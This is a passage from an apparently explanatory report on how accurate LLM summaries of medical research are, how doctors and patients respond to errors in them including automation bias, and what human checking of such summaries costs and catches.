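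Even doctors often disagreed about these labels. Two doctors labelled a sample of facts, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed 69% of the time on whether a review supported a fact. Their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52. They agreed somewhat more on whether an answer covered a reference fact, with a kappa of 0.66.

In one case, the reference fact was that physical rehabilitation beyond the usual amount may bring added benefits after a stroke. The answer stated that more therapy generally improves movement in the later stages of recovery. One doctor thought this covered the reference fact and the other did not. Both views are reasonable, so the exact F1 score partly depends on how strictly the judge reads.

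It is also unclear how well a person would do. The researchers submitted the conclusions of 100 reviews as if they were a system's answers, and these scored 0.95. This shows that the scoring recognises a correct answer, but it is not a human baseline, because each "answer" was a copy of the reference. Another expert who read the same trials would choose different facts to mention and lose points for some of them, though nobody has measured how many. The gap between 0.95 and 0.411 therefore overstates how far the best model tested is behind a human expert.

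The comparison between settings is more reliable because the same scoring rules apply to both. o3-deep-research's score fell by 0.17 when the researchers blocked the published review, and strict labelling is unlikely to explain that drop. Doctors therefore have most reason to distrust an LLM's conclusion on a question that no reviewer has yet answered.

### Comparisons with human writers

Comparing LLMs' answers directly with people's avoids the need for a perfect reference answer. In the best such test, by Lozano and colleagues, ten headache specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word answer to a clinical question. A Claude Sonnet model, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions using PubMed abstracts. Each specialist then assessed the answers to five of the other questions, without knowing who or what had written each answer. This gave 200 assessments, with scores out of 10.

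| | Specialists | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

The specialists' answers did not score significantly higher than Claude's on any measure. But the 0.8-point difference in usefulness only just missed significance (p = 0.057), so a larger study might well have confirmed it. When the assessors picked a favourite from each set of four, they chose the specialist's answer 26 times out of 50, about twice as often as expected by chance.

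The assessors' comments suggest why. They valued answers that interpreted the evidence for a clinician, and criticised ones that merely listed findings. One assessor wrote that a specialist "seemed to be trying to help readers interpret the data as a clinician". But another thought a GPT-4o answer was perhaps more useful than the specialist's because it gave dose ranges.

The assessors correctly identified the specialist's answer 64% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect and some may have favoured an answer because they thought a colleague had written it. The comparison was also demanding for the LLMs because the human writers had an average of almost 22 years' experience and knew that colleagues would judge their work. On the other hand, a headache specialist had helped refine the LLMs' instructions, help that few users could get. The LLMs produced their answers in early 2025, so the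 results are weak evidence about current models.

Medical librarians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported a more favourable result for an even older model. They have searched the literature and written syntheses for the centre's clinicians for more than twenty years. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, without web search, on 216 questions that librarians had already answered. The tests ran in March and April 2024. Pairs of librarians had identified the critical points in each original answer. GPT-4 covered all of them for 180 questions (83.3%), some for 35, and none for 1.

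This is far above the recall of any system in SciConBench, but the tests differ. The librarians looked for a few main conclusions, while each Cochrane conclusion contained about ten detailed facts on average. For a question on treating low blood sodium, the librarians looked for just three critical points, including that guidelines recommended restricting fluids. The Vanderbilt questions also dated from before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could have learned the answers in training. SciConBench used reviews too new for that.

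The librarians who scored the answers knew which ones came from GPT-4. They did not check the facts it had added, so an answer could contain a serious error and still count as correct. Many of GPT-4's answers also included references that nobody had requested, and the team could confirm the existence of only 60 in a sample of 162. The study is good evidence that an LLM can reproduce the main points of established medical knowledge, but not that its whole answer is safe to use.

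Cancer specialists were less satisfied. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) asked four LLMs to describe, with references, how six treatments for multiple myeloma and a related disease had developed. Two haematologists rated every summary. The study had no human-written summaries for comparison, so it tests whether the LLMs' summaries were good enough to use, not whether people would have written better ones.

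Claude 3.5 did best, averaging 3.92 out of 5 for accuracy, and neither haematologist noticed any invented statements in its summaries. In 8 of their 12 ratings, they thought its summary needed only minimal editing, compared with 4 for GPT-4, 2 for Gemini 1.0 and 1 for Llama. But Claude's summaries often played down or left out the treatments' toxic effects. Cancer drugs can cause severe harm, so a doctor could not weigh up a treatment from such a summary.

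The other models made some mistakes typical of combining studies. GPT-4 cited a trial in patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment when discussing a four-drug combination for newly diagnosed myeloma, and left out PERSEUS, a key trial of that combination in newly diagnosed patients. Llama wrote that one three-drug combination was as effective as another and easier to tolerate, but the trial it referred to had not shown better tolerability. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

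Other comparisons also favoured human writers at tasks that draw on many sources. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models* (2025), Sollini, Pini and colleagues concluded that humans were better at writing a medical systematic review. In *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* (2026), human-written texts on eye medicine were more accurate, more thorough and better organised than those from six LLM tools. OpenEvidence matched the human texts on references, with all 24 complete and accurate, which suggests that good citations do not guarantee a good synthesis. That study used only four prompts and included some old models.

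The gap seems to shrink when people have already combined the studies. In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with human experts on a consensus document about rehabilitation after injuries to the meniscus, a cartilage in the knee. Reviewers generally rated both highly, with no significant differences. A panel of specialists had already agreed on the recommendations, so the LLMs did not have to resolve conflicts between trials.

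## How errors affect clinicians' and patients' decisions

Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found two errors in OpenEvidence's answers that could change a patient's treatment. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine and answered a question about managing miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply.

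A wrong dose in a summary is dangerous because a doctor can copy it straight into a prescription, and too high a dose of many heart medicines can slow the heart or disturb its rhythm. But there is a good chance the error will be caught, because the drug's label gives a maximum dose, prescribing software often warns about high doses, and a pharmacist usually looks at the prescription.

Research that doesn't fit the question is harder to spot, because the study can be real and the summary accurate. For example, doctors use the drug misoprostol both to treat early miscarriage and to induce labour, but typical doses are about 800 micrograms for miscarriage and 25 micrograms for labour. If someone used an accurate summary of a trial on inducing labour to answer a question about miscarriage, the dose would be far too low.

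Either kind of error can harm a patient only if a clinician reads it, believes it, decides that it applies to the patient and acts on it, and nobody else catches it in time. If half of the errors that reached each of these five steps got through, about 3% would end in harm (0.5⁵). The real proportions are unknown and surely differ between errors.

The Wisconsin cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from an association of health librarians in Wisconsin, says that the team reviewed earlier research on OpenEvidence and asked the tool specific questions about drug treatment. The librarians add that earlier studies had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its sources.

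### Why readers believe a wrong summary

A doctor who hasn't read a paper has to judge a summary of it partly by how it reads. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes a study that tested this judgment in twenty emergency medicine and trauma surgery doctors at four German hospitals. Each doctor rated four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts were accurate, and half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on the abstract in 31 of 40 ratings of true abstracts (78%) and 23 of 40 ratings of false ones (58%).

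The doctors were only slightly more willing to act on a true abstract than on a false one (rate ratio 1.35, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.85). Because the interval is wide, they may have had no ability to tell the two apart, or a moderate one.

How much this matters depends on how many summaries are false. In the study, 57% of the abstracts that doctors would have acted on were true. If 97% of all abstracts were true and doctors responded in the same way, almost 98% of those they acted on would be true. But this would be mostly because so few abstracts were false, since the doctors' judgement would raise the share by less than one percentage point.

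The doctors gave true and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. They scored the abstracts they would act on higher on everything except grammar. Yesil concludes that persuasive writing drove their decisions, but a doctor who already finds a claim credible may rate the writing more generously. The study was also small, and doctors may be more careful with a real patient than in a survey.

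Writing style can affect trust even among experts. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had 69 people with machine learning expertise rate abstracts of papers in that field. Each paper had three versions of its abstract: one written by its authors, the same abstract edited by a small Llama model, and one that the model wrote from the full paper. Readers could not reliably tell which was which, though they were confident that they could. They trusted the edited versions most and the fully LLM-written ones least.

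The three versions described the same research, so a summary's wording alone can change how much readers trust a study. Readers' ratings also depended partly on who they thought had written an abstract. Akpinar and colleagues note that in many earlier studies, people trusted a text less when they knew AI had helped write it. Labeling summaries as AI-generated might therefore make readers more cautious, but it would also lower their trust in accurate summaries.

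### Automation bias

People can also accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when they have evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, where pilots sometimes followed automated guidance instead of checking their other instruments.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

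| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A doctor who has used a question-answering service for months without noticing an error may come to trust it in the same way. But the radiologists were rating images, whereas a doctor reading a summary can look up the source.

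Inexperience seems to make automation bias worse in other tasks too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists accept wrong AI output more often. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check. Both findings are worrying for literature summaries, since Patel and colleagues found that 88% of the questions emergency physicians asked OpenEvidence were outside their specialty.

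An LLM's fluent, confident writing might strengthen the bias further. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to an LLM's mistakes. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the recommendations were error-free. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

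*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) recounts one case in which a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease, but the altered recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal. It cited the results of an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, but the physicians had never received any such results.

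Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received the flawed advice. They assessed the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

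These averages understate the effect of a single error, because the second group also had three cases with accurate advice. If both groups scored equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered the average score on the other three by about 23 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

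The physicians were diagnosing patients, not reading about research. But in the ALS case they had the antibody result, which was evidence against the recommendation. An error in a research summary may be harder to notice, because a doctor would usually have to open the paper to find the evidence against it.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

This trial measured the effect of errors in AI advice. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether access itself makes doctors worse. The newsletter AI-Rx misread the result when it attributed the 14-point drop to "AI exposure".

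An earlier trial did include a group without AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose up to six cases using their usual resources, with or without an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it seem to have made little use of its better answers.

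Wrong advice can also be worse than none. Bihorac describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used helped little. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy below the baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though that figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold.

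Whether AI helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose doctors get 74% of cases right on their own, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. If the advice is wrong in half the cases, as it was for Qazi's second group, they get 72.5% right, slightly worse than on their own. If it is wrong in one case in ten, they get 82.5% right. AI improves their overall accuracy as long as its advice is wrong in fewer than 44% of cases. So doctors could follow wrong advice as readily as Qazi's physicians did and still benefit from AI on average, though the wrong advice would leave some patients worse off.

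The trial also can't show that training is useless, because all 44 physicians had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done worse or just as well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions other recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from LLMs when they are also trained in AI.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. Physicians might have followed the same false recommendation just as often if it had come from a textbook or a senior colleague. Researchers could test this by giving doctors identical flawed advice and varying only its stated source. If the source made no difference, warnings about AI in particular would do little good, and it would be better to make the advice more accurate.

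Doctors might also be misled by a textbook containing the same error, which is a good reason not to call the whole effect automation bias. The errors are still just as dangerous to a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis.

### Applying a summary to a patient

A doctor who believes a summary still has to decide whether it applies to the patient, and may get that wrong. Suppose the doctor treating the 70-year-old with weak kidneys asks a chatbot, "Does this drug prevent second heart attacks in people aged 70?" The doctor has forgotten about the kidneys, and the chatbot answers from the trial but leaves out the kidney exclusion. The chatbot might have warned about the kidneys if the question had mentioned them. Even without that, an answer that included the exclusion might have reminded the doctor.

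Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, summarises a paper in JAMA Internal Medicine which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out. To illustrate, suppose the doctor and the chatbot are each wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. If each always corrected the other's errors, a decision would be wrong only when both were, in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If an error by either always made the decision wrong, 19% of decisions would be wrong (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), almost twice as many as if the doctor had worked alone.

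Real decisions probably fall between these extremes. But the errors are often related, as in the kidney example, because the chatbot answers the question the doctor thought to ask. And a doctor who has already settled on a treatment may ask only about its benefits.

A tool that can read the patient's record might catch some of these mistakes. OpenEvidence's version for hospitals can combine a patient's record with the literature, and the company claims that more than 60% of questions asked at Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, now draw on both. It could flag the weak kidneys even if the doctor forgot them. But it could also misread the record or rely on an old test result, and Seugling points out that the company's announcement included no data on accuracy or on how patients fared.

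The doctor's next step also affects whether anyone else will notice the error. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in the treatment of infections, predicts that automation bias will lead to errors of commission, in which a doctor does something harmful. One example is starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a serious fungal disease. A pharmacist may question that prescription. But if a summary wrongly describes a useful treatment as ineffective, the doctor may never prescribe it, so the pharmacist would have no prescription to question.

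Colleagues and later checks can't be relied on to catch every error. In one study, most physicians missed significant errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Even so, a 2024 policy from the US Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians responsible for any harm from their use of AI, as quoted in Ashoo's *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026).

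### When patients read the answers themselves

Patients often have less chance of catching an error, and can act on one without anyone else knowing. Someone taking the invented heart-attack drug might read that it "doubles the risk of serious bleeding" and stop taking it, with no pharmacist to check that decision. The statement is true, but the risk rises only from 1% to 2%, and by stopping, the patient gives up a similar-sized reduction in the risk of another heart attack.

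Patients can reach the wrong conclusion even when the model they use is accurate. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. They had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

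| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the LLMs | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with an LLM did no better than the control group on either task. The researchers attribute this to how people and models interact. A user might leave out an important symptom, for example, or fail to recognise the best of several suggestions. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

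Part of this problem disappears when someone reads a summary of a trial, because they don't have to describe any symptoms. But they still have to work out whether the people in the trial were similar to them, what a relative risk means and whether the benefit is worth the side effects. A summary rated highly for accuracy could still leave a patient with the wrong idea. The models are also old, and newer ones may produce better questions or clearer explanations.

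In a BMJ Open study, half of the answers that five popular chatbots gave to evidence-based health questions were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The study assessed what the chatbots wrote, so it can't show how many readers would have believed the answers or acted on them.

Research on how wording affects lay readers has a similar limit. Boutron's trials of news stories found that spin made treatments seem more beneficial, and Peters and colleagues found that verb tense slightly changed how widely people thought a result applied, but both measured opinions rather than decisions. Researchers could better test AI plain-language summaries by giving them to some patients who face a real choice of treatment, giving others summaries written by experts, and comparing what the two groups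 understood, chose and later regretted.

### Harm to actual patients

The trials by Qazi, Goh and others tested how people respond to advice on written cases, so no patient was put at risk. The clearest evidence of harm in real care comes from much older software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of ECGs that such software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent blood clots, and both kinds of drug can have serious side effects.

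In that study, clinicians corrected about three-quarters of the errors, and fewer than half of the remaining ones led to unnecessary treatment. Errors in literature summaries may follow the same pattern, but the proportions could be quite different because summaries take longer to check. A cardiologist can check an ECG label against the recording in seconds, while checking a summary means finding and reading at least one paper.

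Harm from a literature summary is also harder to trace. The hospital keeps the ECG, so researchers can compare the software's label with it years later. But a doctor who looks something up on a phone may leave no sign of it in the patient's record. If the 70-year-old with weak kidneys takes the heart-attack drug and has a serious bleed, the bleed will look like a known side effect, and perhaps nobody will ask what the doctor had read.

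The total harm can therefore only be inferred, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how often an answer leads to harm, which nobody has measured. Patel and colleagues report that by June 2026 about 700,000 clinicians were each asking OpenEvidence almost 40 questions a month, and that about half of those questions concerned clinical decisions. That makes roughly 14 million such questions a month. If one answer in 100,000 led to harm, about 140 patients would be harmed each month, compared with about 14 if the rate were one in a million.

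Such estimates also leave out the patients who benefit. Some of those 14 million answers will have corrected a doctor's mistake or pointed to a better treatment, and these cases are as hard to trace as the harmful ones. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to compare outcomes for similar patients whose doctors did and did not have access to the service, ideally by introducing it in different hospitals at randomly assigned times.

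## Checking by people: what it involves and how well it works

Most advice on using LLMs safely in medicine relies on a person to check their output. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) covers 21 sources on hallucinations, which are invented or unsupported statements from an LLM. Human oversight was among the remedies these sources proposed most often. But only five were empirical studies, and those mainly tested models and technical fixes rather than how well people catch errors.

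Checking a summary means comparing it with its sources and with the patient's case before acting on it. Ashoo, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, divides this into three steps. He considers the first straightforward and the second slow, and he doubts that anyone has time for the third.

### The three levels

| Level | What to open | What to compare | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
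| 1. Does the source exist and contain the claim? | The cited paper and its PubMed record | The claim and the passage that should support it | Invented references, papers about something else, retracted papers | Missing details and misleading figures |
| 2. Does the summary report the source correctly? | The full article and the trial's registry entry | Population, comparison, outcome, numbers, harms and certainty | Wrong numbers, omissions, overgeneralisation, most spin | Studies that the summary doesn't cite, fabricated data |
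| 3. Does the conclusion follow from all the evidence and fit this patient? | A recent systematic review or guideline, newer trials, the patient's record | The conclusion and the whole body of evidence; the people studied and the patient | Missing trials, overstated certainty, unsuitable treatments | Unpublished trials, facts missing from the record |

At level one, the reader opens the link, confirms that the title and authors match, and searches the text for the figure or outcome in the claim. PubMed and the journal's own site are safer to use, because copies elsewhere may lack a retraction notice. Ashoo points out that an AI tool could help the reader find the relevant passage faster by quoting it. The reader would still need to find the quotation in the paper, since an LLM can also misquote.

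Level two works best when the reader finds the six items in the full article first and then looks for each one in the summary, because checking the summary sentence by sentence can miss omissions. The registry entry can reveal outcome switching. A reader can't finish this level if a paywall blocks the full article.

For level three, the reader has to look beyond the cited papers because, as Ashoo warns, a recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is real and every statement is defensible. No doctor can do a systematic review for each question, so the practical method is to find a recent review or guideline and then look for trials published since. If nobody has reviewed the question, the doctor can't fully verify the conclusion. The doctor also compares the trial participants' ages, other illnesses and other medicines with the patient's.

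### One answer checked at all three levels

Suppose a 74-year-old man has just had his first heart attack. His kidneys are healthy, but he had a bleeding stomach ulcer two years ago. His doctor asks a question-answering service about the invented heart-attack drug, giving his age and the heart attack but not the ulcer. The service replies:

> In a randomised trial of 10,000 people aged 55 to 75, the drug cut second heart attacks by 25% over three years. Serious bleeding occurred in only 2% of those who took it. The drug also lowers the risk of stroke. It is a good option for this patient.

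The first two sentences cite the original trial, and the third cites another paper.

At level one, the doctor finds that both papers exist. The trial's abstract contains the first two claims, giving a relative risk of 0.75 for heart attacks and a bleeding rate of 2.0%. The other paper reports how quickly healthy volunteers cleared the drug from their blood. It does not count strokes, so the doctor disregards the claim about them.

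**Level two.** The answer left out the bleeding rate with placebo. In the trial, the drug prevented one heart attack and caused one extra serious bleed for every 100 people treated. The answer also left out the kidney exclusion, but this patient would have been eligible for the trial. The doctor now has an accurate account of the trial and might still prescribe the drug, because many patients would accept a risk of bleeding to avoid a heart attack.

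At level three, a search turns up the trial in people over 75, which the answer did not cite. That trial did not show a benefit, though its confidence interval was wide enough that the drug may still help older people. But the patient will soon be 75 and would spend most of the three years in that age group.

The doctor then checks the patient's record and finds the ulcer. Suppose the ulcer raises the patient's risk of a serious bleed over three years to 4% without the drug. If the drug doubles that risk, as it did in the trial, the risk becomes 8%. Among 100 patients like him, the drug would cause four extra serious bleeds and prevent perhaps one heart attack. The drug is therefore probably a bad option for him, and the doctor could not have learned this by checking the answer against its sources.

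### How many errors people catch

A study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026 tested whether junior clinicians could spot hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. According to Ashoo, the clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. If a clinician had a 15.8% chance of spotting each error independently, they would have a 71% chance of missing both errors in an answer that contained two (0.842²).

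The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Greater care may not help much if an invented statement sounds plausible, because nothing prompts the reader to look it up. Automation bias, which even physicians with AI training showed in Qazi's trial, may also contribute.

The study used simulated encounters, a single model from 2024 and only junior staff. Ashoo notes that its results may not apply to experienced physicians. They also don't reliably show how many errors a reader would catch by working through the cited papers at levels one and two. Even less is known about level three, where Ashoo found little direct evidence on whether physicians notice a wrong synthesis when all of its citations are accurate.

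Clinicians did better at finding omissions in a small study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Without help from software, they found 50.4% of the important information that LLM summaries had left out. They may have done better because they had the source text and were reviewing the summary for errors, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The experiment was preliminary, with 75 reviews, and the project dealt mostly with patients' records rather than research papers.

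Omissions may not be especially hard for people to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing text with planted mistakes caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This suggests that a person who has the source can find both kinds of mistake.

### What a full check costs

Jung and colleagues report that the doctors who labelled facts for SciConBench needed about 6 minutes per fact. A conclusion from o3-deep-research contained 34.2 facts on average when the system could access the Cochrane review, so checking one at that rate would take about 205 minutes, or 3.4 hours. Across all the systems tested, the average number of facts ranged from 15.7 to 53.6, which would take between 1.6 and 5.4 hours to check. A clinician who asks OpenEvidence 40 questions a month would need about 136 hours a month,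 most of a full-time job, to check the answers if each contained 34 facts.

The doctors spent some of those 6 minutes copying out supporting excerpts and justifying each label, which an ordinary reader could skip. But they also saved time because they did not have to find the sources and could check several facts against the same review. For almost half of the facts, they only had to look in a single paragraph, which was probably quicker than searching a full review. Even so, they often disagreed about the labels, so one person's check would not settle every claim.

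Simple facts take less time to check. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted details such as participant numbers and results from trial papers. They took 83 seconds per item when they had a draft to check from an LLM called LEADS. At that speed, 34 facts would take 47 minutes. Most summaries mix simple figures with broader judgements, so a full check probably takes between 47 minutes and 3.4 hours. Neither estimate includes time to search for trials that the summary missed.

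### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Ashoo asks what a doctor gains from an AI answer if checking it means reading the studies, interpreting them and weighing them against other evidence, which is most of the work the answer was supposed to save.

Tests with systematic reviewers show that this isn't always so. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction done entirely by people with extraction done by a Claude model and checked by a person. The data came from 63 studies and were extracted for six real reviews.

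| | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Checking Claude's work saved a median of 41 minutes per study and was at least as accurate as working without it. The time saved is approximate because the researchers had trouble recording time consistently. The two researchers who used LEADS also worked faster with a draft than without one (114 seconds per item without), and their accuracy was 0.85 with a draft and 0.80 without. They said the drafts contained mistakes but helped them find the right place in the paper, whereas without a draft they spent much of their time reading the whole paper.

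AI can also speed up the search for other studies, which is part of level three. In the same project, 15 clinicians each chose relevant studies from lists of 30 candidates. With LEADS ranking and assessing the candidates, they took 449 seconds per list, compared with 580 seconds without it, and found slightly more of the right studies. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports a larger time saving of 44%, but with only two participants.

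These time savings depended on people checking AI extractions that were often incomplete. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that LLMs extracting data for meta-analyses were usually right about what they included but often left out key information. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found that half of the extractions by Elicit, an AI research tool, differed from or only partly matched a human reviewer's. Missing items were also the most common error in both of Gartlehner's groups, so checkers should spend much of their time looking for omissions.

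The reviewers saved time because they would otherwise have had to read every paper. A doctor between appointments would more likely have opened a guideline or UpToDate, or not looked anything up. Ashoo's objection largely holds for that doctor, since a full check would take far longer than reading a guideline. The objection is weaker for a doctor who was going to read the trial anyway, because a draft summary can show where to look.

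### Checking only the claims that drive the decision

Most readers have time to check only a few claims. The obvious choices are those that would change the treatment if they were wrong. For the heart-attack drug, these might be the size of the benefit, the bleeding rate in both groups, who was excluded and the dose. Checking four claims would take 24 minutes at the SciConBench doctors' pace and under 6 minutes at the LEADS researchers' pace.

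Allaf and Ozcan (2026) give a reason to choose claims this way in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They tested five LLMs on 100 questions about orthodontics and graded the answers by how serious their errors were. They point out that a simple count of hallucinations treats an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol as equal, although they would lead a clinician to act very differently. An invented protocol could harm a patient, while an invented citation wastes the reader's time.

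A selective check leaves most of the summary untested. If the reader checks four of 34 facts, 30 remain. At the 3.6% rate of contradicted facts found in Claude Sonnet 4.5's conclusions, about one of those 30 would be contradicted on average. That error may well be harmless, but a reader who skipped it was only guessing that it was. For example, the length of a trial can look like background, but it matters if the patient needs treatment for ten years.

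Omissions are a bigger problem because readers can't check a claim that isn't there. The systems that Jung and colleagues tested left out 55% to 85% of the facts in the Cochrane reviewers' conclusions. The researchers warn that a missing harm or caveat can change a decision even if it barely affects a system's score. In the example, the answer didn't mention ulcers, so a doctor who picked claims from it to check would never have checked for them.

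One partial remedy is to decide what to look for before reading the answer. A doctor who has written down "bleeding with and without the drug" will notice if the answer gives only one rate. This works only for harms the doctor already suspects. To find an unexpected harm that the LLM left out, the doctor would still have to open the paper.

### What expertise adds, and who can check what

Level one takes the least expertise, though checking some claims takes a little. A reader has to know, for example, that a study of how the body absorbs a drug can't show which dose is safest. At level two, understanding trials helps more than knowing the disease. A reader who understands trials will ask for the bleeding rate in the placebo group, whatever the drug. Level three depends most on knowledge of the field. The haematologists who rated summaries of myeloma treatments already knew about the PERSEUS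 trial, so they could see that GPT-4 had left it out.

There is some evidence that inexperienced people are worse at catching errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an LLM's draft note described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited the draft removed this error, and the least experienced one left it in. One error proves little. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them. The trial included only novices, so it can't show whether more experienced people would have done better.

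A **clinician** is best placed to judge whether a treatment suits the patient, and can usually do level two if they have time to read the article. But experience in one specialty may not help much in another, and clinicians often ask about fields outside their own.

A **medical librarian** can do level one quickly and can handle the search at level three, including newer trials, the latest systematic review and any retractions. Librarians can often open paywalled articles, but they usually leave the clinician to decide whether the findings apply to a patient. A thorough search takes longer than an appointment, so it makes most sense for questions that come up repeatedly, such as which drug a ward should use as standard.

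A pharmacist can check the dose, interactions and contraindications (reasons not to give a drug) against the drug's label and the patient's other medicines. This check can catch contraindications that AI tools miss. Heydari and Alavi describe a 2025 test of eight AI systems on clinical pharmacy problems in which 75% overlooked contraindications. But pharmacists usually receive only the prescription, not the summary behind it, so they may have no reason to question an exaggerated benefit.

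A patient can check that a link works, that the study tested people rather than animals, and that those people had the patient's illness and were about the same age. Cochrane's plain-language summaries let patients compare an AI answer with a systematic review without reading the full report. Patients can also ask their doctor how many people in 100 benefit or are harmed with the drug and without it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* suggests that AI should help patients explain to their doctor what they have noticed and learned, what remains uncertain, and what they want to ask.

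Patients may also know things that nobody else in this process does. If another hospital treated the 74-year-old's ulcer and never sent the notes, he may be the only person who can tell the doctor about it.

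## Checking by software: automated fact-checking and safer tool design

A person can take hours to fully check one answer, but software similar to SourceCheckup can check every claim before the answer reaches the reader.

### How a checker works

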